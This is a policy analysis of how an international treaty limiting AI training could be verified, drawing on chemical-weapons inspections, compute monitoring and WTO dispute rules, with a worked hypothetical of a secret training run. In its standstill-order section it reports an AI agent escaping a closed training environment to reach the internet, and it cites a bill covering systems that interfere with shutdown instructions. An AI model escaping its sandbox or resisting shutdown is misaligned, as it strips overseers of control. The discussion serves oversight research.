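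- A monitoring network would collect data on electricity grids, exports of chips and the use of cloud computing, along with readings that operators volunteered.
- Inspectors would visit sites after an anomaly or a state's request, and would make routine visits to the most important facilities.
- Certain computing anomalies would automatically trigger a challenge inspection.

One argument is that states don't use challenge inspections against a violator with a powerful protector, so the system can't depend on a state being willing to accuse. Syria, which Russia protected, fits this explanation. The wider record fits it less well, because no state has requested a challenge inspection of any country, with or without such a protector.

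The automatic trigger would help with more of the reasons for non-use than its supporters mention. No government would have to reveal intelligence, because the alarm would come from shared data. There would be no accuser to retaliate against, and an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the people who set the threshold without giving an accuser's rival a diplomatic victory. If alarms led to a few inspections every year, nobody would take one as an extraordinary insult. The test-ban treaty's sensor network is only partly automatic, because a member state still has to look at the data and request an inspection.

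False alarms could overwhelm the system. Suppose the network monitored 500 large data centres and each set off a false alarm every two years. The organisation would carry out 250 needless inspections a year, or nearly five a week, and a country with a fifth of the sites would face 50 of them, far above MIRI's limit of 20. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but let more secret training go undetected. A sensible compromise would be to freeze the computer records, give the operator a few hours to explain the anomaly, and send inspectors only if the explanation failed.

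The network would also collect much better data on honest operators than on dishonest ones, because only willing operators would volunteer readings. Governments control most data about their own electricity grids, and a secret site could have its own generators. Chip exports seem the most promising source, because a seller abroad would have records of chips that the buyer's government had never registered. A gap between chips sold and chips registered might be a better trigger than unusual activity at a known site, although it would not show inspectors which building to visit.

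Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave how to set the triggers to later work, and they do not explain whether a council could stop an inspection after an alarm. If it could, the proposal would need the Convention's rule that an inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to block it. Requiring a vote to approve the inspection would bring back the problem the trigger is meant to solve, because governments would again have to take sides against a particular state.

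They acknowledge that the comparison with chemical weapons fails in places. Inspectors at the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. AI also changes every 6 to 24 months, so inspection methods would need constant revision. Third, and less convincingly, they argue that inspectors would have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, because sarin has no civilian use but chips can train either medical models or cyberweapons. Under a limit on FLOP, inspectors would only have to count operations. The OPCW also deals with chlorine and many other chemicals that have ordinary uses.

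The same data support the choice of an international inspectorate. Chennery and colleagues find that international institutions are responsible for 9 of the 13 challenge procedures in the database, although they run only about a fifth of all the arrangements. The sample is small and counts arrangements in treaties rather than inspections that took place, so it shows whom negotiators trusted to handle accusations but not how well those institutions did the job. For the near term, Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments oversee the AI laboratories in their own countries while states prepare an international body.

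### Plans that rely on continuous monitoring

Other proposals take less from the Convention. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, use it as a model for governing materials with both peaceful and dangerous uses. They call it one of the strongest examples of a worldwide ban on a class of weapons, and draw on its combination of supply controls, inspections and joint enforcement. This is a fair description of the destruction of declared stockpiles, but a poor one of how the OPCW has dealt with governments that hide weapons.

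*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) draws lessons from the OPCW's challenge inspections and its lists that sort chemicals by risk, but warns that comparisons with earlier treaties have significant limitations. The lists may be more useful than the inspections. An AI treaty could put the largest clusters in a top tier with constant monitoring and leave small ones alone, roughly as MIRI does with its limits.

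*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of verification and draws on the IAEA's distinction between checking that a declaration is correct and checking that it is complete. Continuous monitoring is good for checking correctness, because meters and cameras can show whether a registered cluster is used as declared. To check completeness, a treaty would still need challenge inspections to find clusters that no one registered.

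*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an international AI agency that would start with remote monitoring and add trial inspections later. Inspectors could check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment. These checks would be quick and expose few secrets. They should be easier to negotiate than the right to search any building in the country, but they would be less useful against a secret site.

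Monitoring also has to catch a violation early enough for someone to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this timing for an agreement like Plan A, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In Plan A the United States and China pause the development of the most advanced AI in 2035 and restart it in 2040. Both declare their computing capacity, inspectors count the chips, and all training takes place in audited clusters.

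In Gan's model, computing capacity keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A country that cheats later can therefore cheat faster, because it has more chips waiting. The model works in three steps:

1. At the start, a country that is six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After 24 months of the pause it would need only 5.74.
2. The less time the other side has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and monitoring costs money.
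3. Once the time to respond falls below 6.89 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to at least one side.

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it means the agreement is never worthwhile. Plan A's pause is supposed to last 60 months.

These figures depend on assumed costs, benefits and growth rates, so the exact months mean little, but any delay in responding uses up the same limited time. If a slow council added three months to the response, the time left to respond would fall below 6.89 months once the catch-up time fell below 9.89 months. Interpolating between Gan's figures puts that at around month 7 instead of month 19. A deadline for findings could therefore help to preserve an agreement, and it would need to get shorter as the stock of chips grew.

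Martin and Kelly (2026) are more optimistic. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain the development and use of advanced AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. In Gan's model, restraint can be worthwhile for both sides, but so can racing if each expects the other to race. Audits would then have to both detect cheating and reassure each government early enough that it doesn't race as a precaution.

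### The critics' case

Akash Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, doubts that institutions like the OPCW can enforce anything against a major power's wishes. In *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024), Wasil points out that the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges but that Russia blocked stronger measures in the UN Security Council. When the United States determined in 2024 that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, Russia faced American sanctions but no official OPCW investigation. Wasil concludes that such bodies can supply valuable facts but enforcement depends on national governments.

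Wasil writes that the OPCW can remove a member, but Article VIII of the Convention forbids this, which is why Syria kept its membership. Wasil also writes that Russia lost its seat "on the OPCW", which presumably means its seat on the Executive Council, since Russia is still a member.

Wasil's main point about enforcement holds despite these errors, but the Syrian case also supports a different conclusion about voting. The OPCW's Council and Conference, where Russia had no veto, both acted against Syria over Russia's objections, while the Security Council, where it had one, did not act. Major powers can obstruct any treaty, but a veto makes this much easier, and the November MIRI draft gives a veto to two of them.

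Daley has a different worry, which applies even to governments that want the treaty to work. No monitoring system can prove that a country has no secret training, so someone has to make a political decision about how much doubt to accept, and opponents of a treaty can always describe one more way to cheat. During the test-ban debates, opponents of a ban correctly pointed out that a large underground cavity could muffle a nuclear explosion. People disagreed about how practical this was, and science alone could not settle how much risk to accept.

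Daley thinks that the problem feeds on itself:

1. A government fears that inspectors will learn its secrets, so it limits what they can see.
2. The limits leave other governments with more doubt.
3. Their domestic critics use the doubt to demand more access.
4. The demand for access makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Better AI makes this problem worse, because software that can spot a banned training run in electricity data can also work out a laboratory's schedule. Daley proposes "filterability", which means that monitoring should show whether a state is complying and reveal as little else as possible, and that the inspected state should be able to check what others collected. It is still uncertain whether engineers can achieve this against a hostile government.

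The MIRI draft does almost the opposite. Its inspectors may give the council only relevant information, but its technical body must give the United States and China everything it has, including the inspection results. This unfiltered sharing is meant to make up for the vetoes. If Daley is right, it would also make both governments more reluctant to let anyone collect the information. A council with more members and no vetoes would have less need for unfiltered sharing.

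The doubt that Daley describes would remain even with deadlines, but a treaty could stop governments from reopening the argument in every case. Before the treaty took effect, governments would have to agree how large a secret training run the system must detect, how quickly and with what probability. The council would then have a standard to apply at its deadline. Daley also wants speed, including a quick challenge process and monitoring during training. A system that discovers a banned model only after someone has copied it provides "information, not a warning".

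### Talks between the United States and China

By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss the dangers of AI but had announced no limits on training and no inspection rights. In September, fear of catastrophic risks put AI at the top of the agenda for a meeting between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The meeting led to an official dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

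The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed that they needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported this agreement in November, but no written statement from the talks contained it, so neither side has anything specific that inspectors could check.

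The incident channel resembles the hotline between officials of the two governments that Scher and colleagues recommend as one of the first steps. They would begin with such measures and more openness about data centres, then add the rest of the treaty in stages. They accept that, when they wrote, governments did not yet have the political will for the treaty.

Commentators disagree about what would change that. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a deal that binds both. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it set shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, says Washington has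 been far too slow to recognise that China wants to overturn the existing order. A government that believed this would presumably demand very intrusive inspections but be unwilling to accept them at home.

Inspection rules have tended to come late. The IAEA's standard inspection agreement dates from the early 1970s. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* puts that thirteen years after the agency's founding. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing ideas for monitoring nuclear explosions, and negotiators then used those ideas in the 1996 test-ban treaty. Daley suggests that American and Chinese specialists start similar work on AI in much shorter cycles, perhaps unofficially. They would test what each monitoring method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.

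## A suspected training run worked through on the treaty's timetable

Whether five days is a long wait depends on how much of a training run can be completed in that time. In this invented case, a country called Norland suspects that its neighbour Estovia is using an undeclared data centre to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in the MIRI draft. Norland has seen new cooling equipment on the roof of a closed aluminium works, and it cannot trace 5,000 chips that a dealer sold to an Estovian firm.

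The suspicion is correct. Estovia has 5,000 H100-equivalents in the building, and it starts the run in the same hour that Norland requests an inspection. This timing favours the inspectors, because a real accuser would usually notice a run only after it had started.

A site of this size would be fairly easy to hide because it would need little power. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, lists a data centre with about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. At the same power per H100-equivalent, Estovia's site would need about 8 megawatts, a small fraction of what an aluminium smelter uses.

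### How long the run takes

In training, an H100 spends part of its time waiting for data, so it falls short of its top speed of 990 trillion operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume 50 percent utilisation when they estimate training costs. At that rate, one chip performs about 4.28 × 10¹⁹ operations a day (990 × 10¹² × 0.5 × 86,400). A run of 10²⁴ FLOP therefore takes about 23,400 H100-days.

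The table also gives the time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest known training run:

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 32 years |
| 5,000 (Estovia) | 4.7 days | 6.4 years |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 117 days |
| 760,000 | 44 minutes | 15 days |

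The last row is the size of Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026, the largest that Epoch AI had observed by then. The record has doubled every seven months since August 2024, when it was 80,000.

Real runs are often less efficient than this. The DeepSeek-V3 technical report gives about 2.7 million chip-hours of main training on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At that size, the run took 54 days to perform roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about 35 percent of the chips' top speed at 16-bit precision. At the same efficiency, Estovia would need 6.7 days instead of 4.7. But 8-bit arithmetic roughly doubles the top speed, so a very good team might finish sooner.

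Leading developers train for much longer than Estovia does because they choose much larger runs. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has multiplied by about 1.4 each year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and methods.

A low limit can therefore be broken quickly. Estovia can cross 10²⁴ FLOP in under five days. A run like Grok 4's would take two weeks even in the largest data centre of May 2026, so inspectors who got in on day 5 could interrupt it. The Convention's timetable fails mainly on small runs, which are less dangerous for now, since dozens of existing models exceed the limit. But if the operations needed for a given ability kept falling by two-thirds a year, within six years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as capable as Grok 4, though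 a treaty that restricted research would presumably slow this down.

### Estovia on the Convention's clock

Suppose the early steps go as fast as the Convention permits. The Director-General notifies Estovia as soon as the request arrives, and the inspectors land 12 hours later. From then on, Estovia takes all the time the Convention allows it.

| Hours after the request | Inspection | Share of the run completed |
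|---|---|---|
| 0 | Norland sends its request, and Estovia receives notice | 0% |
| 12 | The Council's time to block the inspection ends, and the inspectors land | 11% |
| 24 | Estovia must start recording vehicles that leave | 21% |
| 36 | Estovia must accept the perimeter or propose another | 32% |
| 48 | The inspectors reach the perimeter | 43% |
| 112 | They are still outside | 100% |
| 120 | Estovia lets them in | Finished 8 hours ago |
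| 204 | The inspection ends | |
| About 324 (day 14) | Preliminary report | |
| 924 (day 39) | Final report | |
| No limit | Finding | |

The inspectors spend the last 64 hours of the run outside the fence, even though Estovia has met every deadline. By the time they submit the final report, the same chips could have repeated the run eight times.

The outcome depends heavily on the number of chips. For each wait, the table below gives the smallest cluster that could complete 10²⁴ FLOP before it ended, if the run began when the wait did:

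| Wait | Length | H100-equivalents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access within 24 hours of notice | 1 day | 23,400 |
| The Convention's notice and access limits | 5 days | 4,700 |
| The MIRI draft's answer to a question, then access | 6 days, plus the council's decision | 3,900 |
| The Convention's answer to a question, then notice and access | 15 days | 1,600 |
| The Convention's final report | 38.5 days | 600 |

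The MIRI draft's process is slower than going straight to a challenge inspection under the Convention, because Norland apparently has to ask Estovia for an explanation first. A treaty could easily fix this by letting Norland ask for an explanation and request an inspection at the same time.

If the inspectors got access after 24 hours, with no question beforehand, they would find Estovia's run about a fifth complete. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would still arrive too late, because no realistic travel time is short enough. The treaty would need another way to stop such a run or a way to detect it before it began.

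### What late inspectors could still prove

When the inspectors enter at hour 120, Estovia has had eight hours to clean up. In a chemical plant this would hardly matter, because traces of the weapons can survive thorough cleaning. In a data centre the evidence varies a great deal in how long it lasts:

| Evidence | How long it may last | What it shows | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Years, if nobody moves them | How large a run was possible | Nothing about what they computed |
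| Electricity records | Months or years in a utility's billing files | When the building was busy, and roughly how much it could have computed | A site with its own generator may leave only fuel receipts |
| Computer logs | Days to months, depending on the settings | Which programs ran, when and on how many chips | The operator can delete or forge them unless outsiders hold copies |
| The trained model | As long as the owner keeps it there | What was trained, and its abilities | The owner can copy it elsewhere and erase the original within minutes |
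| Staff | Years | What the work was for | They may be loyal or afraid |

The chips are the best evidence in this case. Servers holding 5,000 H100s, eight to a server, would weigh some 80 tonnes at about 130 kilograms each, so Estovia could hardly remove them all unnoticed. The chips don't prove that anyone trained a model, but the MIRI draft makes it a breach to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared facility, so inspectors could establish one violation by counting. The Convention's approach of listing what states must declare works better here than trying to reconstruct what happened.

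Power records are more useful for clearing a state than for convicting it. Estovia's run uses about 900 megawatt-hours. If a reliable meter recorded only a tenth of that for the building, 5,000 H100s could not have completed the run there. A high reading proves much less, since other heavy computing also uses a lot of electricity. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) think it would be hard to tell training from other work by power use alone when a government is trying to deceive inspectors. They consider it more feasible if inspectors get temporary access to the code, because the inspectors could then learn the pattern of power use for each kind of work.

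Even finding the model might not settle the matter. A common rule of thumb puts the operations in training at six times the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) it learned from. For a model with 100 billion parameters:

- 1.5 trillion tokens give 9.0 × 10²³ FLOP, which is under the limit.
- 1.7 trillion tokens give 1.02 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is over it.

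Inspectors can count the parameters in the file, but the file does not record how much text was used in training, so they need logs or witnesses when a run is near the limit. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and protection for whistleblowers to work well. In Estovia, witnesses would probably matter more than any machine, because an engineer can still remember the run after someone has erased the disks.

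### Why watching the gate is not enough

A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. At hour 112, while the inspectors were filming lorries at the exits, Estovia could send the model to another city in under three minutes over an ordinary 10-gigabit connection.

The Convention's standard exit monitoring covers only vehicles. Part X, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets the inspectors and the state agree on additional measures, including sensors, and in theory those could include a monitor on the network cable. But Estovia would have to consent, and it has good reason to refuse.

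Limiting the speed of the connection might be more acceptable than cutting it off. At one megabit a second, staff could still send email, but copying the model over it would take 18.5 days. The inspectors would have to find every cable and radio link, though. Someone could also carry the model out on a drive unless the treaty allowed searches of people, as the MIRI draft does.

### How long it takes to identify the work

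Suppose Estovia says its chips were forecasting the weather. Scher and Thiergart describe testing such a claim by repeating part of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. If the results match the records, the records are probably genuine.

Repeating 1 percent of Estovia's run would take about 1.8 days on 128 chips, which fits within the 84 hours the Convention allows on site. Inspectors also don't need many samples. If one in ten of the recorded pieces of work were false, 30 random samples would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one.

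Agreeing on the rest could take weeks. The two governments would need a neutral data centre that leaks neither side's secrets, and Estovia would have to hand over its programs and data. The method also requires records made during the work. If Estovia kept none, there would be nothing to repeat, and it could blame a disk failure for the missing records.

Scher and Thiergart wrote in November 2024 that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before use. AI tools have improved a great deal since then and may speed up the engineering, but they will do less to shorten the time two hostile governments need to test each other's equipment for hidden flaws. For inspections in the near future, a treaty should be written on the assumption that inspectors can count chips in a day or two but may be unable to identify the chips' workload within 84 hours.

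### A standstill order at notification

Under a standstill order, Estovia would have to stop the suspected run and preserve its files as soon as it received notice of the inspection. The Convention has no such rule and allows a state to continue normal work at the site.

Stopping quickly is technically possible. OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) covers the company's safeguards from training to release, and its *Control Room* describes the central system it uses to stop jobs. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and it also halts the output if Control Room itself fails. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the delay occurs because stored permissions take time to expire, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

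OpenAI's figure applies to research work in which a model produces output, including the attempts a model makes at tasks during some kinds of training. It does not show that a company could stop an entire training run that fast, because a model mostly learns from existing text in the first and usually largest stage of training.

Two months earlier, on 20 September, an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a closed training environment. An alert went off about 12 minutes after its first successful message, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that the run was supposed to stop automatically but did not, and that staff took about two and a half hours to end it by hand. Such a delay hardly matters for a cluster like Estovia's, because 5,000 chips complete only 2 percent of the suspected training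 run in that time. A site with 760,000 H100-equivalents could complete three runs of that size.

The bigger difficulty is that Estovia, unlike OpenAI, does not want its run to stop, and it may deny that the data centre exists. A standstill order is still useful against such a government, because breaking it is a separate offence that is easier to prove than the training. If the logs stop an hour after the notice, or the electricity meter shows the building still running at full power, the council can find a breach without knowing what the chips were computing. The treaty would have to state that destroying records after notice is itself a breach, because otherwise a state hiding a violation would do better to erase everything.

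The order must cover the model as well as the building. Stan reports that experts doubt "kill switches" because large models run across many data centres, some of which the developer may not control. Estovia could likewise save its half-trained model, send it to another site and resume training there.

A bill in the US Congress offers a procedure that a treaty could adapt. The House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after a serious incident, such as a system interfering with an instruction to shut it down. The steps are as follows:

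1. The company carries out the order, preserves the model and its operating data, and confirms that it has done so.
2. The government checks this by audit, remote data or on-site inspection.
3. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile.
4. The Secretary has five days to decide. If the Secretary does nothing, the request fails.
5. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

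A company that breaks an order could be fined $20 million a day. The bill applies only to companies with at least $500 million a year in revenue from the technology, and nobody could fine a foreign government this way. But the bill's approach of stopping first and arguing afterwards is right for a training run that lasts days.

An innocent state loses computing time under such an order. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the data centre with 700,000 H100-equivalents at $35 billion. If the equipment lasts four years, each idle day wastes about $24 million. A seven-day order, the longest the bill allows for the request and the decision together, would waste $168 million there and $1.2 million at a site with 5,000 chips. These figures leave out lost customers, who might include hospitals and banks.

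Rivals could easily abuse such orders. If a government used all 20 of the yearly inspections in the MIRI draft against one data centre, seven-day orders would keep it idle for 140 days. To reduce this danger, a treaty could let the council lift an order by the same vote that blocks an inspection, and could require new evidence for a second order against the same site. It could also make a government that abused the orders pay for the lost time. A charge of $168 million a week would deter abuse, which a share of the inspectors' air fares would not.

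### Monitoring before there is a suspicion

Collecting most of the facts beforehand is a slower but more reliable way to shorten the factual stage. At a declared data centre, inspectors could already have counted the chips, installed meters and received regular copies of the logs. When a suspicion arose, they would compare the new readings with the old ones, without first having to learn the layout of the site.

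Scher and Thiergart think limiting the connections between groups of chips is one of the more promising tools. Each group of 128, for example, would have fast links inside it and slow links to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but they could not efficiently share the work of one large training run. A single group would need about six months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so inspectors would have time to act. The equipment needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code. Because ordinary services could continue, the limit could also replace most of a standstill order at declared sites and avoid much of the $24 million daily cost.

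This would not have stopped Estovia, whose data centre was not registered. For hidden sites, Scher and Thiergart recommend following the chips from the factory, because secret buildings are hard to find and the supply chain is narrow. Servers around the world could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a signal. A reply within one thousandth of a second means the chip is less than 150 kilometres from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. If 5,000 registered chips stopped replying, Norland could ask for an inspection before Estovia had finished installing them. But each chip identifies itself with a secret key, and a government that extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

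Monitoring has limits at large declared sites too. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators keep accounts of what their chips do and show that too few chip-hours are left over for a prohibited run. Whether this works depends on the size of the run. A site with 760,000 H100-equivalents has about 277 million chip-days a year:

- A run of 10²⁴ FLOP uses 23,400 of them, or less than 0.01 percent.
- A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses about 11.7 million, or 4 percent.

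Inspectors could plausibly account for 96 percent of a data centre's work, but not 99.99 percent. Such accounting could therefore rule out another run like Grok 4's, but not one like Estovia's. To rule that out, the site would also need limits on the connections. This is another reason to ask whether the treaty's limit has to be as low as 10²⁴.

Monitoring would burden everyone all the time, whereas a standstill order costs money only when someone makes an accusation. Operators would have to install equipment, redesign some systems and trust foreign inspectors not to pass on secrets. Errors would also be more frequent, because meters break and chips fail without anyone cheating. If one chip in a thousand stopped reporting each month for ordinary reasons, a site with 760,000 would lose track of 760 a month, and within seven months the 5,000 chips in Estovia's cluster could be hidden among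 the ordinary failures. Inspectors would therefore have to collect and count the broken chips.

### A date for the finding

If inspectors got access after 24 hours and spent 84 hours on site, the inspection of Estovia would end four and a half days after notice. If the closing meeting and travel took two more days, and writing took the Convention's 72 hours, the preliminary report would arrive about halfway through day 10. The council could then have until day 14 to decide.

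A deadline for the council would save time only if its members had been waiting for no good reason. That happened in 2020, when the OPCW's Council took 92 days to act on the Ltamenah report. But in Estovia's case, the council would know on day 14 that there were 5,000 undeclared chips and that the building had used a lot of electricity, and it might have no idea what the chips had computed. If the council had to give a single answer, some members would vote against a finding because the evidence of training was weak, and Estovia would announce that the council had cleared it.

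The treaty could avoid this by setting separate dates for separate questions. The council could decide by day 7 whether Estovia had an undeclared cluster, based on a short report the inspectors sent from the site. It could decide by day 14 whether Estovia had obstructed the inspection or broken the standstill order. It could have 45 days to decide whether anyone had trained a model over the limit, with a rule allowing it to reopen the case if an engineer came forward later.

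The early dates carry little risk of error because the inspectors can photograph and count what they find. Mistakes are more likely on the training question, and a short deadline would make them worse. A false finding could lead to sanctions or, under the MIRI draft, an attack on a data centre. A late finding does less harm if a standstill order has already stopped the run. If nothing has stopped it, Estovia finishes the run before day 5, so no date for the finding is early enough.

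### If the council says nothing

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has the best-known rule for when members do not decide in time. When one member accuses another of breaking trade rules, a panel, usually of three experts, writes a report with a legal ruling. Under Article 16 of the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, the members adopt the report within 60 days of its circulation unless a party appeals or the members agree by consensus to reject it. The winner would have to join that consensus, so the members have never rejected a report this way.

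Before 1995, adopting a ruling required consensus, so the losing state could block a ruling against itself, much as the United States and China could under the MIRI draft. The 1995 change made adoption the default, which removed that veto without requiring anyone to win a vote.

Deadlines were much less effective when no default outcome took effect after they passed. WTO panels are supposed to report within six months, or nine at most, but nothing happens automatically when they are late. The panel on the American complaint about European aid to Airbus took almost five years, from July 2005 to June 2010. That case was unusually large, but many ordinary ones have also taken more than nine months.

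The appeals stage did worse. A standing Appellate Body of seven judges, three of whom heard each case, was supposed to rule within 90 days. WTO members had to appoint the judges by consensus, and the United States blocked new appointments, complaining that the judges exceeded their powers and, among other things, ignored the 90-day limit. On 11 December 2019 the number of judges fell from three to one, too few to hear an appeal. A losing state could then prevent a panel's report from being adopted by appealing it, as the United States did that month in a steel dispute with India.

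The default held, but a state that disliked the rulings got around it by blocking a step that still required consensus. In 2020 the European Union, China and other members agreed to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators. The first such appeal, between Colombia and the European Union over frozen fries, finished within 90 days in 2022. The procedure worked because both sides had accepted it beforehand, so it would not help against a state that stays out.

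An AI treaty could copy the WTO's rule but would need a deadline shorter than 60 days, because Estovia could repeat its run 12 times in that period. After the inspectors reported, a small panel of experts would state whether the facts amounted to a breach. Its conclusion would become the council's finding on the due date unless the council rejected it. If the council had the same size and voting rule as the OPCW's, rejection would take 28 of 41 votes. Under such a default, the joint UN–OPCW team's conclusion that Syria was responsible for the Khan Shaykhun attack would have stood in 2017.

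The main objection to the rule is that it gives a few experts great power and makes their errors hard to correct. A mistaken trade ruling costs money, and the loser can usually negotiate, but a mistaken finding of secret training could give a nuclear-armed state a pretext for an air strike. Large countries would also put heavy pressure on the experts, or refuse to join. Under the MIRI draft's two-member council, a finding against China would stand unless the United States agreed to reject it, and it is hard to imagine China accepting that for every question.

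These objections are strong enough to rule out a default finding on whether a state trained a prohibited model, but they are weaker for the narrow questions. If inspectors count 5,000 chips in an undeclared building, or Estovia keeps them out past hour 24, experts have little to get wrong, and the council's failure to decide should not block a finding that the photographs plainly support. The consequences of a default finding should be limited to steps that members can reverse, such as sealing the chips, extending the standstill order and suspending votes. Anything involving force should still need a positive decision.

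The treaty would have to stop governments from disabling the panel by blocking appointments, as happened to the WTO's Appellate Body. Panel members could stay in office until their successors took over. If nobody could hear an appeal within, say, ten days, the appeal should lapse and the finding should stand.
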